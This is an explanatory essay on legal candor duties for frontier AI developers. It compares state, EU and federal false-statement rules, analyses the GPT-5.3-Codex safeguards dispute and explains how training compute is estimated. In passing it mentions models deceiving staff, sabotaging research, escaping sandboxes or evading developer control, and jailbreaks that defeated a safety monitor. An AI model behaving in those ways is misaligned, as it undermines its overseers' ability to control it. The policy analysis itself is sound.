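# Deciding when an uncertain technical claim about an AI system is false, and when it matters

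## What candor duties require of AI developers

A candor duty is a legal duty not to make false or misleading statements to an authority, and sometimes also to give complete information. Drug companies, banks and operators of nuclear plants have had such duties for decades, but they are new for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, called it the first law of its kind in the United States. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act and the US federal false-statements statute partly overlap with these state laws.

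The prohibitions are each a few lines long, but they are hard to apply because much of what a developer tells an authority about a model is an estimate, a test result that holds only under the test's conditions, or an opinion that other experts reject.

### Four statements to an inspector

Suppose an inspector spends a day at a company that has just finished training a large language model. The head of research tells her four things:

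- "We used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it."
- "It scored 31% on our virology test."
- "It cannot walk a novice through making a pathogen."
- "The model is aligned."

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train it. An aligned model is, roughly, one that reliably does what its developers and users intend.

The inspector might doubt all four, but different things would settle each doubt. If she had a year and full access to the company's records and machines, she could work out the compute figure quite closely from the logs, once she knew what to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good outputs). If the company used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the original run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1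 × 10²⁶, which is over the law's threshold of 10²⁶ even though the original run alone is not.

She could also confirm that the test produced a score of 31%. If she ran it again, she might get 28% or 35%, and with better prompts or more attempts per question, perhaps 50%. The 31% describes only one run, but she wants to know how much virology the model can do.

A year of failed attempts to get pathogen instructions out of the model would make the "cannot" claim more believable without proving it, and one success would refute it. Two competent researchers might have all the data from that year and still disagree about whether the model is "aligned", because the field has no agreed test or definition of alignment.

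### The four questions

Whatever the statute, anyone who judges a statement under a candor duty has to answer four questions.

Anyone judging whether a claim is false has to decide first what it means. Suppose a company writes, "We tested the model for biological misuse before release." Most readers would take this to mean that the company tested the version it released. If it tested an earlier version instead, the sentence is false on that reading but arguably true on a more literal one.

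A statement is false if, on a fair reading, it did not match the facts when the speaker made it. A statement can be misleading even if it is literally true, because what it omits or how it is worded leaves a false impression. For example, "Outside experts examined the model" is true if two consultants had access for an afternoon, but an inspector who hears it will imagine a more thorough examination.

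A false statement can be blameless, negligent, reckless or knowing, depending on the speaker's state of mind. Suppose an engineer reports a compute figure that is ten times too low. If a supplier's faulty counter caused the error and nobody could have noticed, the error is blameless. If he skipped a check that careful engineers make, he was negligent. If he saw a warning that the figure might be wrong and sent it anyway, he was reckless. If he had the true figure in front of him, he acted with knowledge.

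Materiality is the requirement that a misstatement be important enough to count, usually because it could influence a decision. An inspector would do nothing differently if a release date were off by a day. But a compute figure on the wrong side of a legal threshold might determine whether the developer has to report to the state at all.

The statutes differ a good deal in whether they punish an engineer for lying about something trivial or for making an honest but disastrous error.

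### The prohibition in three states

California's SB 53 prohibits two kinds of "materially false or misleading statement" (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12(e), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*). A "frontier developer" may not make one about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or about how it manages that risk. A "large frontier developer" also may not make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its safety framework, the published document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

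The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as Senate Bill 315, repeats both prohibitions almost word for word. They also appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

The three states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property damage or loss above $1 billion, and to which the developer would have contributed materially by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

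- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from lawful federal government activity and from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. It also excludes harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

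Under this definition, some of the head of research's four remarks are more clearly about catastrophic risk than others. The claim about novices and pathogens plainly is, and the virology score probably is too. "The model is aligned" bears on evasion of control, though the company could reply that it meant something milder, such as good behaviour towards customers. The compute figure helps determine whether the company is a frontier developer, but it is hard to call it a statement about catastrophic risk or about a framework. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁵ when the truth is 1.1 × 10²⁶ still falls under the statute, because coverage depends on the true figure, but it is much less clear that the understatement itself breaks the prohibition.

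### How "knowingly" left New York's law

New York began with a different rule. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) provided that a large developer must not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents the Act required. The Attorney General would have had to prove knowledge, so careless falsehoods would not have broken the rule. As worded, "materially" modified only "misleading", so any knowing falsehood counted, however small. The ban did not cover a remark to an inspector that had no connection with a required document.

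According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul signed that bill with a memorandum objecting that it lacked specificity and an agreement to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It dropped "knowingly" and added California's good-faith defence, which exempts a statement only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but unreasonable statement therefore gets no protection, so the amended law reaches less blameworthy speakers than the original did. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

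California's legislature adopted a good-faith exemption in the same words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days before passage, lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption therefore softened the California bill, while in New York it replaced a requirement of knowledge and, in that respect, made the law stricter.

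### The five laws compared

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model (a model that can perform a wide range of tasks) for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. In the United States, Section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code is a criminal statute covering false statements in all kinds of federal matters, and it applies to AI developers on the same terms as anyone else.

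| Law | Who must comply | Falsity standard | State of mind | Materiality required? | Defence | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (risk); large frontier developers (own framework) | "Materially false or misleading statement" | None in the ban; enters through the defence | Yes | Good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | $1 million per violation, civil | 1 January 2026 |
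| New York, RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Large developers (over $100 million spent on training compute) | "False or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding required documents | Knowledge | For misleading statements; apparently not for false ones | None | $10 million, then $30 million, civil | Superseded in March 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yes | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million, civil | 1 January 2027 |
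| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yes | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million, civil | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" supplied on request | Intention or negligence | Not in the text | None in the text | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
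| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Anyone, in a matter within federal jurisdiction | "Materially false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statement, or concealment of a material fact by trick, scheme or device | Knowing and willful | Yes | None in the text for honest error, which already defeats the mental element | Fine and, in most cases, up to 5 years in prison | Since 1948 |

The 2025 New York text may have been in effect for about a week. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, records its approval on 19 December 2025. By its own terms, it took effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 2027. That week will probably never matter, but "knowingly" comes from the superseded text and is not the current New York standard.

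Of the five rules, only the EU's makes incompleteness a sufficient ground for a penalty. Suppose the head of research reports the 31% but omits another run, with better prompts, that scored 58%. If the Commission had formally requested all results, the answer would be incomplete, and negligence would be enough for a fine. In the three states, the Attorney General would have to show that the 31% was misleading without the 58%. That looks easy here, but it would get harder if the omitted result came from a different test, since the state prohibitions cover statements, not silence. A federal prosecutor using section 1001 would have to prove a knowing and willful falsehood or a deliberate concealment. The EU rule covers only answers to formal requests, so it would not apply to an informal remark that a developer volunteers.

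The maximum fines differ even more than the wording. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum is $300 million, while the maximum for a first false statement in any of the three states is $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue. New York's enacted text makes $1 million the most a court can impose for a first violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's fines as "starting at $1 million". In New York and Illinois, the bans on misstating catastrophic risk apply to every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about such risk appears to face no civil penalty under those Acts. Neither Act gives private parties a right to sue.

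New York and Illinois also make each large frontier developer file a disclosure statement about its ownership, addresses and contacts. A developer that files false information pays $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. This looks like the easiest of the state rules to apply, because an address is either right or wrong.

### Who receives the statements

The state prohibitions do not specify an audience, so as worded they cover press interviews as well as filings. Most statements the Acts require go to the public or to an agency. The public gets the safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report, which for large developers includes a summary of the risk assessments and their results. Agencies get incident reports and, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. The recipient in California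 is the Office of Emergency Services, in New York a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The summaries sent to agencies are exempt from public-records laws, so outside researchers who might spot an error will usually not see them. From 2028, Illinois will also require audits by private auditors, who may see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to also admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. A false statement to such an evaluator about catastrophic risk could break California's law, because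 that law does not specify an audience. Article 101 would not normally apply, because a private evaluator is not the Commission, and section 1001 would apply only if the statement formed part of a federal matter.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Of the three state laws, only California's could support a case in 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as still in its opening phase in November 2026, with the state still deciding which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports. A public dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex is about how to read OpenAI's own framework.

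An Attorney General will often depend on insiders to learn that a statement was false. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating when employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a violation. New York's amended Act has no such clause.

Illinois's ban on false statements takes effect with the Act on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The ban on misstating compliance with a framework may still have some force during 2027, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols, and a large developer will already have published one for California.

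Federal pre-emption could undo these state laws. President Trump's executive order on a national AI policy framework directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine thought in spring 2026 that the California and New York laws could be "prime targets". A later White House policy framework also called for pre-emption. An executive order cannot displace a state statute without an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Ziosi and her co-authors still described California's law in November as an experiment that could inform federal policy.

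The state Acts also let developers meet some state requirements by following designated federal rules. In New York, a developer may follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, but the ban on false statements still applies. The Illinois clause is broader. A developer that meets a designated federal standard, which must include independent audits, counts as complying "with this Act" to that extent, so a developer accused of a false statement could argue that meeting the standard also satisfies the ban.

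## Working out what a statement asserts

Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its developer made a false statement, because they read the developer's sentence differently. Working out what the sentence asserts takes four steps:

1. Write down the exact words, who said them and when, and the question or requirement they answered.
2. List the readings that a reasonable person in the audience could give those words.
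3. For each reading, write down the facts that would make it true.
4. Check each reading against the record.

An answer's meaning depends on the question, so a judge cannot interpret "Yes, all of them" without knowing what the inspector asked. Finishing the third step before starting the fourth also helps, because a judge who already knows the record will be tempted to pick the reading that gives the expected verdict.

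A statement is false if it is false on every reasonable reading. If it is true on every reasonable reading, it is not false, though it may still mislead. If it is true on some readings and false on others, the result depends on which party the ambiguity counts against, and that is a question of law. If the record doesn't contain enough to establish how the statement should be read, the right entry is "unknown".

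### Two versions of "High"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do that by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

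Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, more carefully says that the company was "treating" the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

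Altman's sentence has two reasonable readings. He may have been reporting a classification, which would make the sentence true once OpenAI had assigned that classification. Or he may have been claiming that the model had the ability, which would be true only if the model could do what the definition describes. Fortune took the second reading and told readers that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to make real cyber harm possible.

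Nobody had established that ability. OpenAI used three benchmarks as warning signs: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's threshold on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 tries, while its predecessor completed 8. But OpenAI wrote that passing all three was necessary but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. The model solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

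The system card's sentence is true. Altman's statement correctly reports the classification, but whether it is true as a claim about the model's ability is unknown. OpenAI would look certain that the model was dangerous if an investigator quoted only Altman, and doubtful if they quoted only the card.

### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said that a High cyber classification required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking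 the framework could also break the law.

Breaking a framework and misdescribing compliance with it are separate violations. A company that skipped a safeguard and openly admitted it would have committed only the first. OpenAI violated a duty of candor only if it said something false or misleading about what it had done.

The best sentence to test is in the introduction to the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI was responding to its commitment in the framework to publish information about the safeguards it had implemented for any model beyond a High threshold. The readings differ over which safeguards are "associated".

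| Reading of "the associated safeguards" | What would make the sentence true | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Those against misuse by outsiders | OpenAI had refusal training, monitoring, account enforcement and access limits in place | OpenAI describes all of them. True |
| All those listed for High cyber capability, whatever the model's autonomy | OpenAI's misalignment safeguards met the framework's High standard, or its internal use of the model was not "large-scale" | OpenAI concedes that its internal monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need. Probably false |
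| All those listed, but misalignment safeguards only for a model with long-range autonomy | The model lacked long-range autonomy | OpenAI relied on proxy tests and expert judgment, and had no robust test. Unknown |
| All those listed, but a showing that the model lacks autonomy satisfies the misalignment requirement | OpenAI had made an adequate case that the model lacked autonomy | The same tests and judgment, which may or may not be adequate. Unknown |

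The misuse reading has some support in the context. The card goes on to describe defences against "threat actors", and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, gives only misuse safeguards as examples. But OpenAI defended itself differently. In a note near the end of the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a model classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in later versions.

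OpenAI could perhaps have argued instead that the High requirements did not yet apply, but the note did not include this argument. The framework's duties apply to models that "cross" a threshold, and OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence of a crossing.

### Was the framework ambiguous?

The disputed requirement is in a table row for High cyber capability, where one column describes the risks and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, in a passage about models that could bypass the company's sandboxing or monitoring.

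OpenAI has a fair argument based on this layout. Each safeguard presumably addresses a risk in the column beside it. If the risk of a model evading control arises only when the model also has long-range autonomy, the matching safeguard should be needed only then.

But the drafters put limits in the safeguards column when they wanted to, restricting misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. They added no limit for autonomy. A second table in the framework also counts against OpenAI. For long-range autonomy, it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response for any model that is High or Critical in any category. If autonomy combined with any High capability already leads to a report, the separate requirement in the cyber row adds little unless it applies without autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the second table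 lists only "potential" responses, while the cyber row requires one of them.

Several critics thought the text was clear. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project later wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had come to the same view.

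The best evidence for OpenAI's reading comes from a critic writing ten months before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on the site AI Lab Watch in April 2025, calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety". Yet it says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability" for triggering them, and that the framework "is unclear". The critique also says that the framework accepts a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that a model is safe, which is the source of the last reading in the table. Elsewhere, it treats cyber capability as the only clear trigger for misalignment safeguards. The critic therefore found OpenAI's eventual reading possible, but less likely than the Midas Project's.

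That seems right to me on the text: the Midas Project has the better reading, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI reads the sentence about safeguards as true only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access) where the attack requires it.

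A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. "Did not demonstrate" is a narrower claim than "does not have", and it is true if the model fell short on OpenAI's tests, even if those tests were poor. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

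Other evidence in the card is mixed. The model failed on CyScenarioBench and on a scenario that required it to evade active defences, which suggests that it could not yet run a difficult attack alone. But OpenAI also wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. None of this shows whether the model met the framework's definition.

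The two definitions also overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity because it automates attacks from end to end, and a model that does this without human direction comes very close to meeting the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out end-to-end automation, so it treated the model as High. It also wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy, and it treated the model as lacking that ability. The same kind of uncertainty therefore led to extra safeguards in one case but not the other. These positions don't contradict each other, but an inspector should ask why OpenAI used different defaults.

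She should also ask for records that would settle more of the entries in the table: figures on how many employees used the model internally and for what, the proxy results with any pass marks set beforehand, the Safety Advisory Group's reasons, and drafts of the framework from before April 2025. Drafts that tied the requirement to autonomy would support OpenAI's account of what it meant, but they would not change what outside readers could see.

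The public record contains no ruling on the dispute. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, mentioned no investigation or penalty and noted that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

The evidence so far supports the claim that OpenAI broke its framework more strongly than the claim that it misled anyone. In the card, OpenAI disclosed its narrower interpretation, that it lacked a robust autonomy test, and that its internal monitoring was weak. Someone who read only the introduction could still get the wrong idea, since it mentions "activating the associated safeguards" without warning that one listed safeguard might be missing.

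### "Past due" loans and the rule in *Harra*

American courts have had to decide how to treat statements that are true on one reasonable reading of a reporting term and false on another. The leading example concerns Wilmington Trust, a bank with many short-term construction loans. Borrowers paid interest each month and owed the principal at the end. When the 2008 financial crisis left many of them unable to repay the principal, the bank did not count a loan as "past due" if the borrower was still paying interest and the bank was arranging an extension. According to one tally in the trial record, the bank reported $8.5 million in past-due loans, but the total was $296.6 million when the loans it left out were included.

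A jury convicted four executives of making false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve, among other crimes. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit threw out the convictions in *United States of America v. Robert V.A. Harra, Jr* (FindLaw).

The SEC had asked for loans that were "contractually past due 90 days or more", without defining the phrase. The bank's contracts treated failure to repay at the end date as a default, but they also let the bank extend a loan repeatedly, for any length of time, without telling anyone. So a loan could reasonably count as past due or not during an extension. The Federal Reserve's instructions had one rule for loans with regular interest payments and another for loans with interest due at the end, but these loans had both kinds of interest. A third regulator used almost the same wording, and had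 posted an answer online saying that a loan under an informal extension was not past due.

The Third Circuit held that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, prosecutors can prove a statement false by showing that it was false under every reasonable reading of the requirement. Alternatively, they can show that their own reading is the only objectively reasonable one and that the statement was false under it. The jury decides which readings are reasonable, and prosecutors can rely on the plain text or on experts who explain how people in the trade use a term.

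The court treated falsity and intent as separate elements, so someone who tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth has not made a false statement. Proof that the executives privately accepted the government's reading and meant to lie would therefore not be enough. The government conceded that the bank's reports were true on the executives' reading and had not shown that reading to be unreasonable, so the court ordered acquittals on the false-statement counts. It sent the conspiracy and securities-fraud counts back for a new trial on a separate theory, that the bank had extended loans in bulk to hide its troubles from investors.

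### Who should pay for a vague term?

Suppose prosecutors charged a developer in OpenAI's position with falsely telling a federal agency that it had activated every safeguard its framework required. If *Harra* applied, they would have to show either that no reasonable person could read an autonomy condition into the framework, or that the model did have long-range autonomy. On the first point, Calvin and Adler might testify for them, but the defence would cite the AI Lab Watch critique, much as the Wilmington Trust executives relied on the third regulator's online answer. On the second, neither side could prove its case, because there is no robust test for long-range autonomy.

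The developer would probably win the dispute, because it would have written the condition, chosen its meaning after the dispute began, and run the only tests of whether the model met it. A developer that expected this result would have good reason to keep its framework vague.

The reasoning in *Harra* does not support giving developers that advantage. The Third Circuit relied on fair warning, the principle that a regulator must say clearly what it wants reported before it can punish someone for misreporting. The bank did not write the phrase "contractually past due" and could not change it, whereas a developer writes its own framework, knows what it meant, and can publish a clarification whenever it likes. Similarly, contract law has long let courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

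In civil cases, then, ambiguity should count against the developer. An authority could hold the developer to the reading that a competent outsider would most likely take from the published text, unless the developer had published a narrower meaning before it acted. OpenAI's note would have come too late under this rule, because the safeguards at issue concern internal use and OpenAI was already using the model internally when it published the note. The company would have to show that its internal use was not large-scale, that its safeguards were good enough, or that outsiders would more likely have read the framework its way. Whether OpenAI sincerely held its own reading would affect the good-faith defence but not what the words meant.

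It makes sense to keep the *Harra* rule in criminal cases, even when the developer wrote the term. The defendant could go to prison, prosecutors must prove falsity beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury should not convict someone for choosing the second-best reading of a sentence.

A serious objection to reading frameworks against developers is that they will respond by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that defined risk tiers but attached no binding mitigations to them. People can at least argue about what a vague promise requires, but a developer can't breach an empty one under any rule of interpretation. Legislators can address this by requiring minimum content, including a definition and a test for any condition that switches a safeguard on or off. An agency can also ask a developer in writing, before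 a launch, what a term means and hold it to the answer. Either step would have been an easy way to avoid the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### True answers that mislead

The classic case of a true answer that misleads is *Bronston v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was answering questions under oath about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

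The Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. He had answered a question about himself with a fact about his company, and the Court thought the lawyer should have noticed and asked again. An inspector could easily make the same mistake. If she asks whether the new model has ever escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment in which developers test it), and the head of research replies, "The previous model did once, in March," she still doesn't know whether the new one has. She should write down the question and keep asking it until she gets a yes or a no.

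In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that bans false statements without mentioning misleading ones. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. After the bank failed, he received an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed it by phone, saying he thought he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under the statute, which prohibits knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the loans. The lower courts upheld the conviction because his words were at least misleading.

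The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. "False" means not true, and a misleading statement can be true. A surgeon who tells a patient, "I've done a hundred of these surgeries," may be telling the truth even if 99 of the patients died. Congress had also written "false or misleading" into many other statutes, where "or misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered misleading statements. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found Thompson's statements false.

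Whether a statement is false still depends partly on context. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked whether he had borrowed $269,000. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a child who eats all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says, "I ate three." She did eat three, but in context she is claiming to have eaten only three. Bronston's answer is harder to call false on these grounds, because it changed the subject instead of understating an amount.

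The red-team results for GPT-5.3-Codex show how much it can matter whether a statute bans misleading statements as well as false ones. OpenAI disclosed that outside-style attacks on one of its safety monitors produced six complete universal jailbreaks, which defeated the monitor on all six test requests, and 14 partial ones, which worked on at least four of the six. If another developer had the same results and an inspector asked how many universal jailbreaks its testers had found, "three" would be false in context, like the child's answer. "Six" would be true if "universal" means all six requests, but it would leave out 14 attacks that nearly qualified. That answer is probably safe under a statute that bans only false statements. If the statute also bans misleading ones, an authority could argue that the answer made the monitor look much stronger than it was.

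Section 1001 does not use the word "misleading", so the reasoning in *Thompson* probably limits its ban on false statements too. The state AI laws do use the word, which may also weaken the protection an ambiguous term gives a developer in a state case. An Attorney General who cannot show that a sentence was false on every reasonable reading could still argue that it was misleading because most of its audience would have taken it in the untrue sense.

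## Judging a training-compute figure

Of the head of research's four claims, "We used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it" is the easiest to judge, because the company's chips carried out a definite number of operations. But developers estimate that number from a few inputs rather than counting each operation, and they must also decide which operations to include. Either step can introduce errors, and the decision about what to include often makes the bigger difference.

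Errors matter most near a legal threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

### Two ways to estimate compute

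The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The hardware method works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

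C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, and H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved.

The architecture method works from the model. For some large, dense language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of training tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, which gives the 6.

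Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. It runs 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days, and estimates utilisation at 35%.

- **Architecture:** 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **Hardware:** 4,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is about 13% higher, and the two fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Neither calculation contains a mistake.

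At full speed, the chips could have done about 3.11 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If they did 9.6 × 10²⁴, utilisation was 31%, not 35%. The total passes 10²⁵ at just over 32%, so an inspector who wants to know whether the model is above that threshold should ask how the company arrived at 35%.

Utilisation is often the least certain input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. For the cluster in the example, that range would put the total between 6.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁵. The Commission assumed 50% in the hardware examples in its annex.

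### Checking one method against the other

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates for models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer with full logs should usually do better than that. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts.

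The hardware and architecture estimates can also agree closely without confirming each other. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula cancels out the peak speed and gives back the architecture estimate, so the two figures match exactly even if the token count is wrong. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' own activity counters.

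A training-compute figure can also be wrong because peak speed depends on the number format. A chip that manages 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers can typically do twice that with 8-bit numbers. If a company trains in 8-bit and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but then multiplies by the 16-bit peak, its total will be half what it should be. The guidelines count every operation equally whatever the format, so training in 8-bit doesn't justify the lower total.

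The usual architecture-related mistake is to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. For such a model, P should be the number of active parameters. Using the total can overstate the compute several times over.

### What the 30% margin excuses

The European Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute if, as far as they can judge, the result is correct "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". It expects them to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainties.

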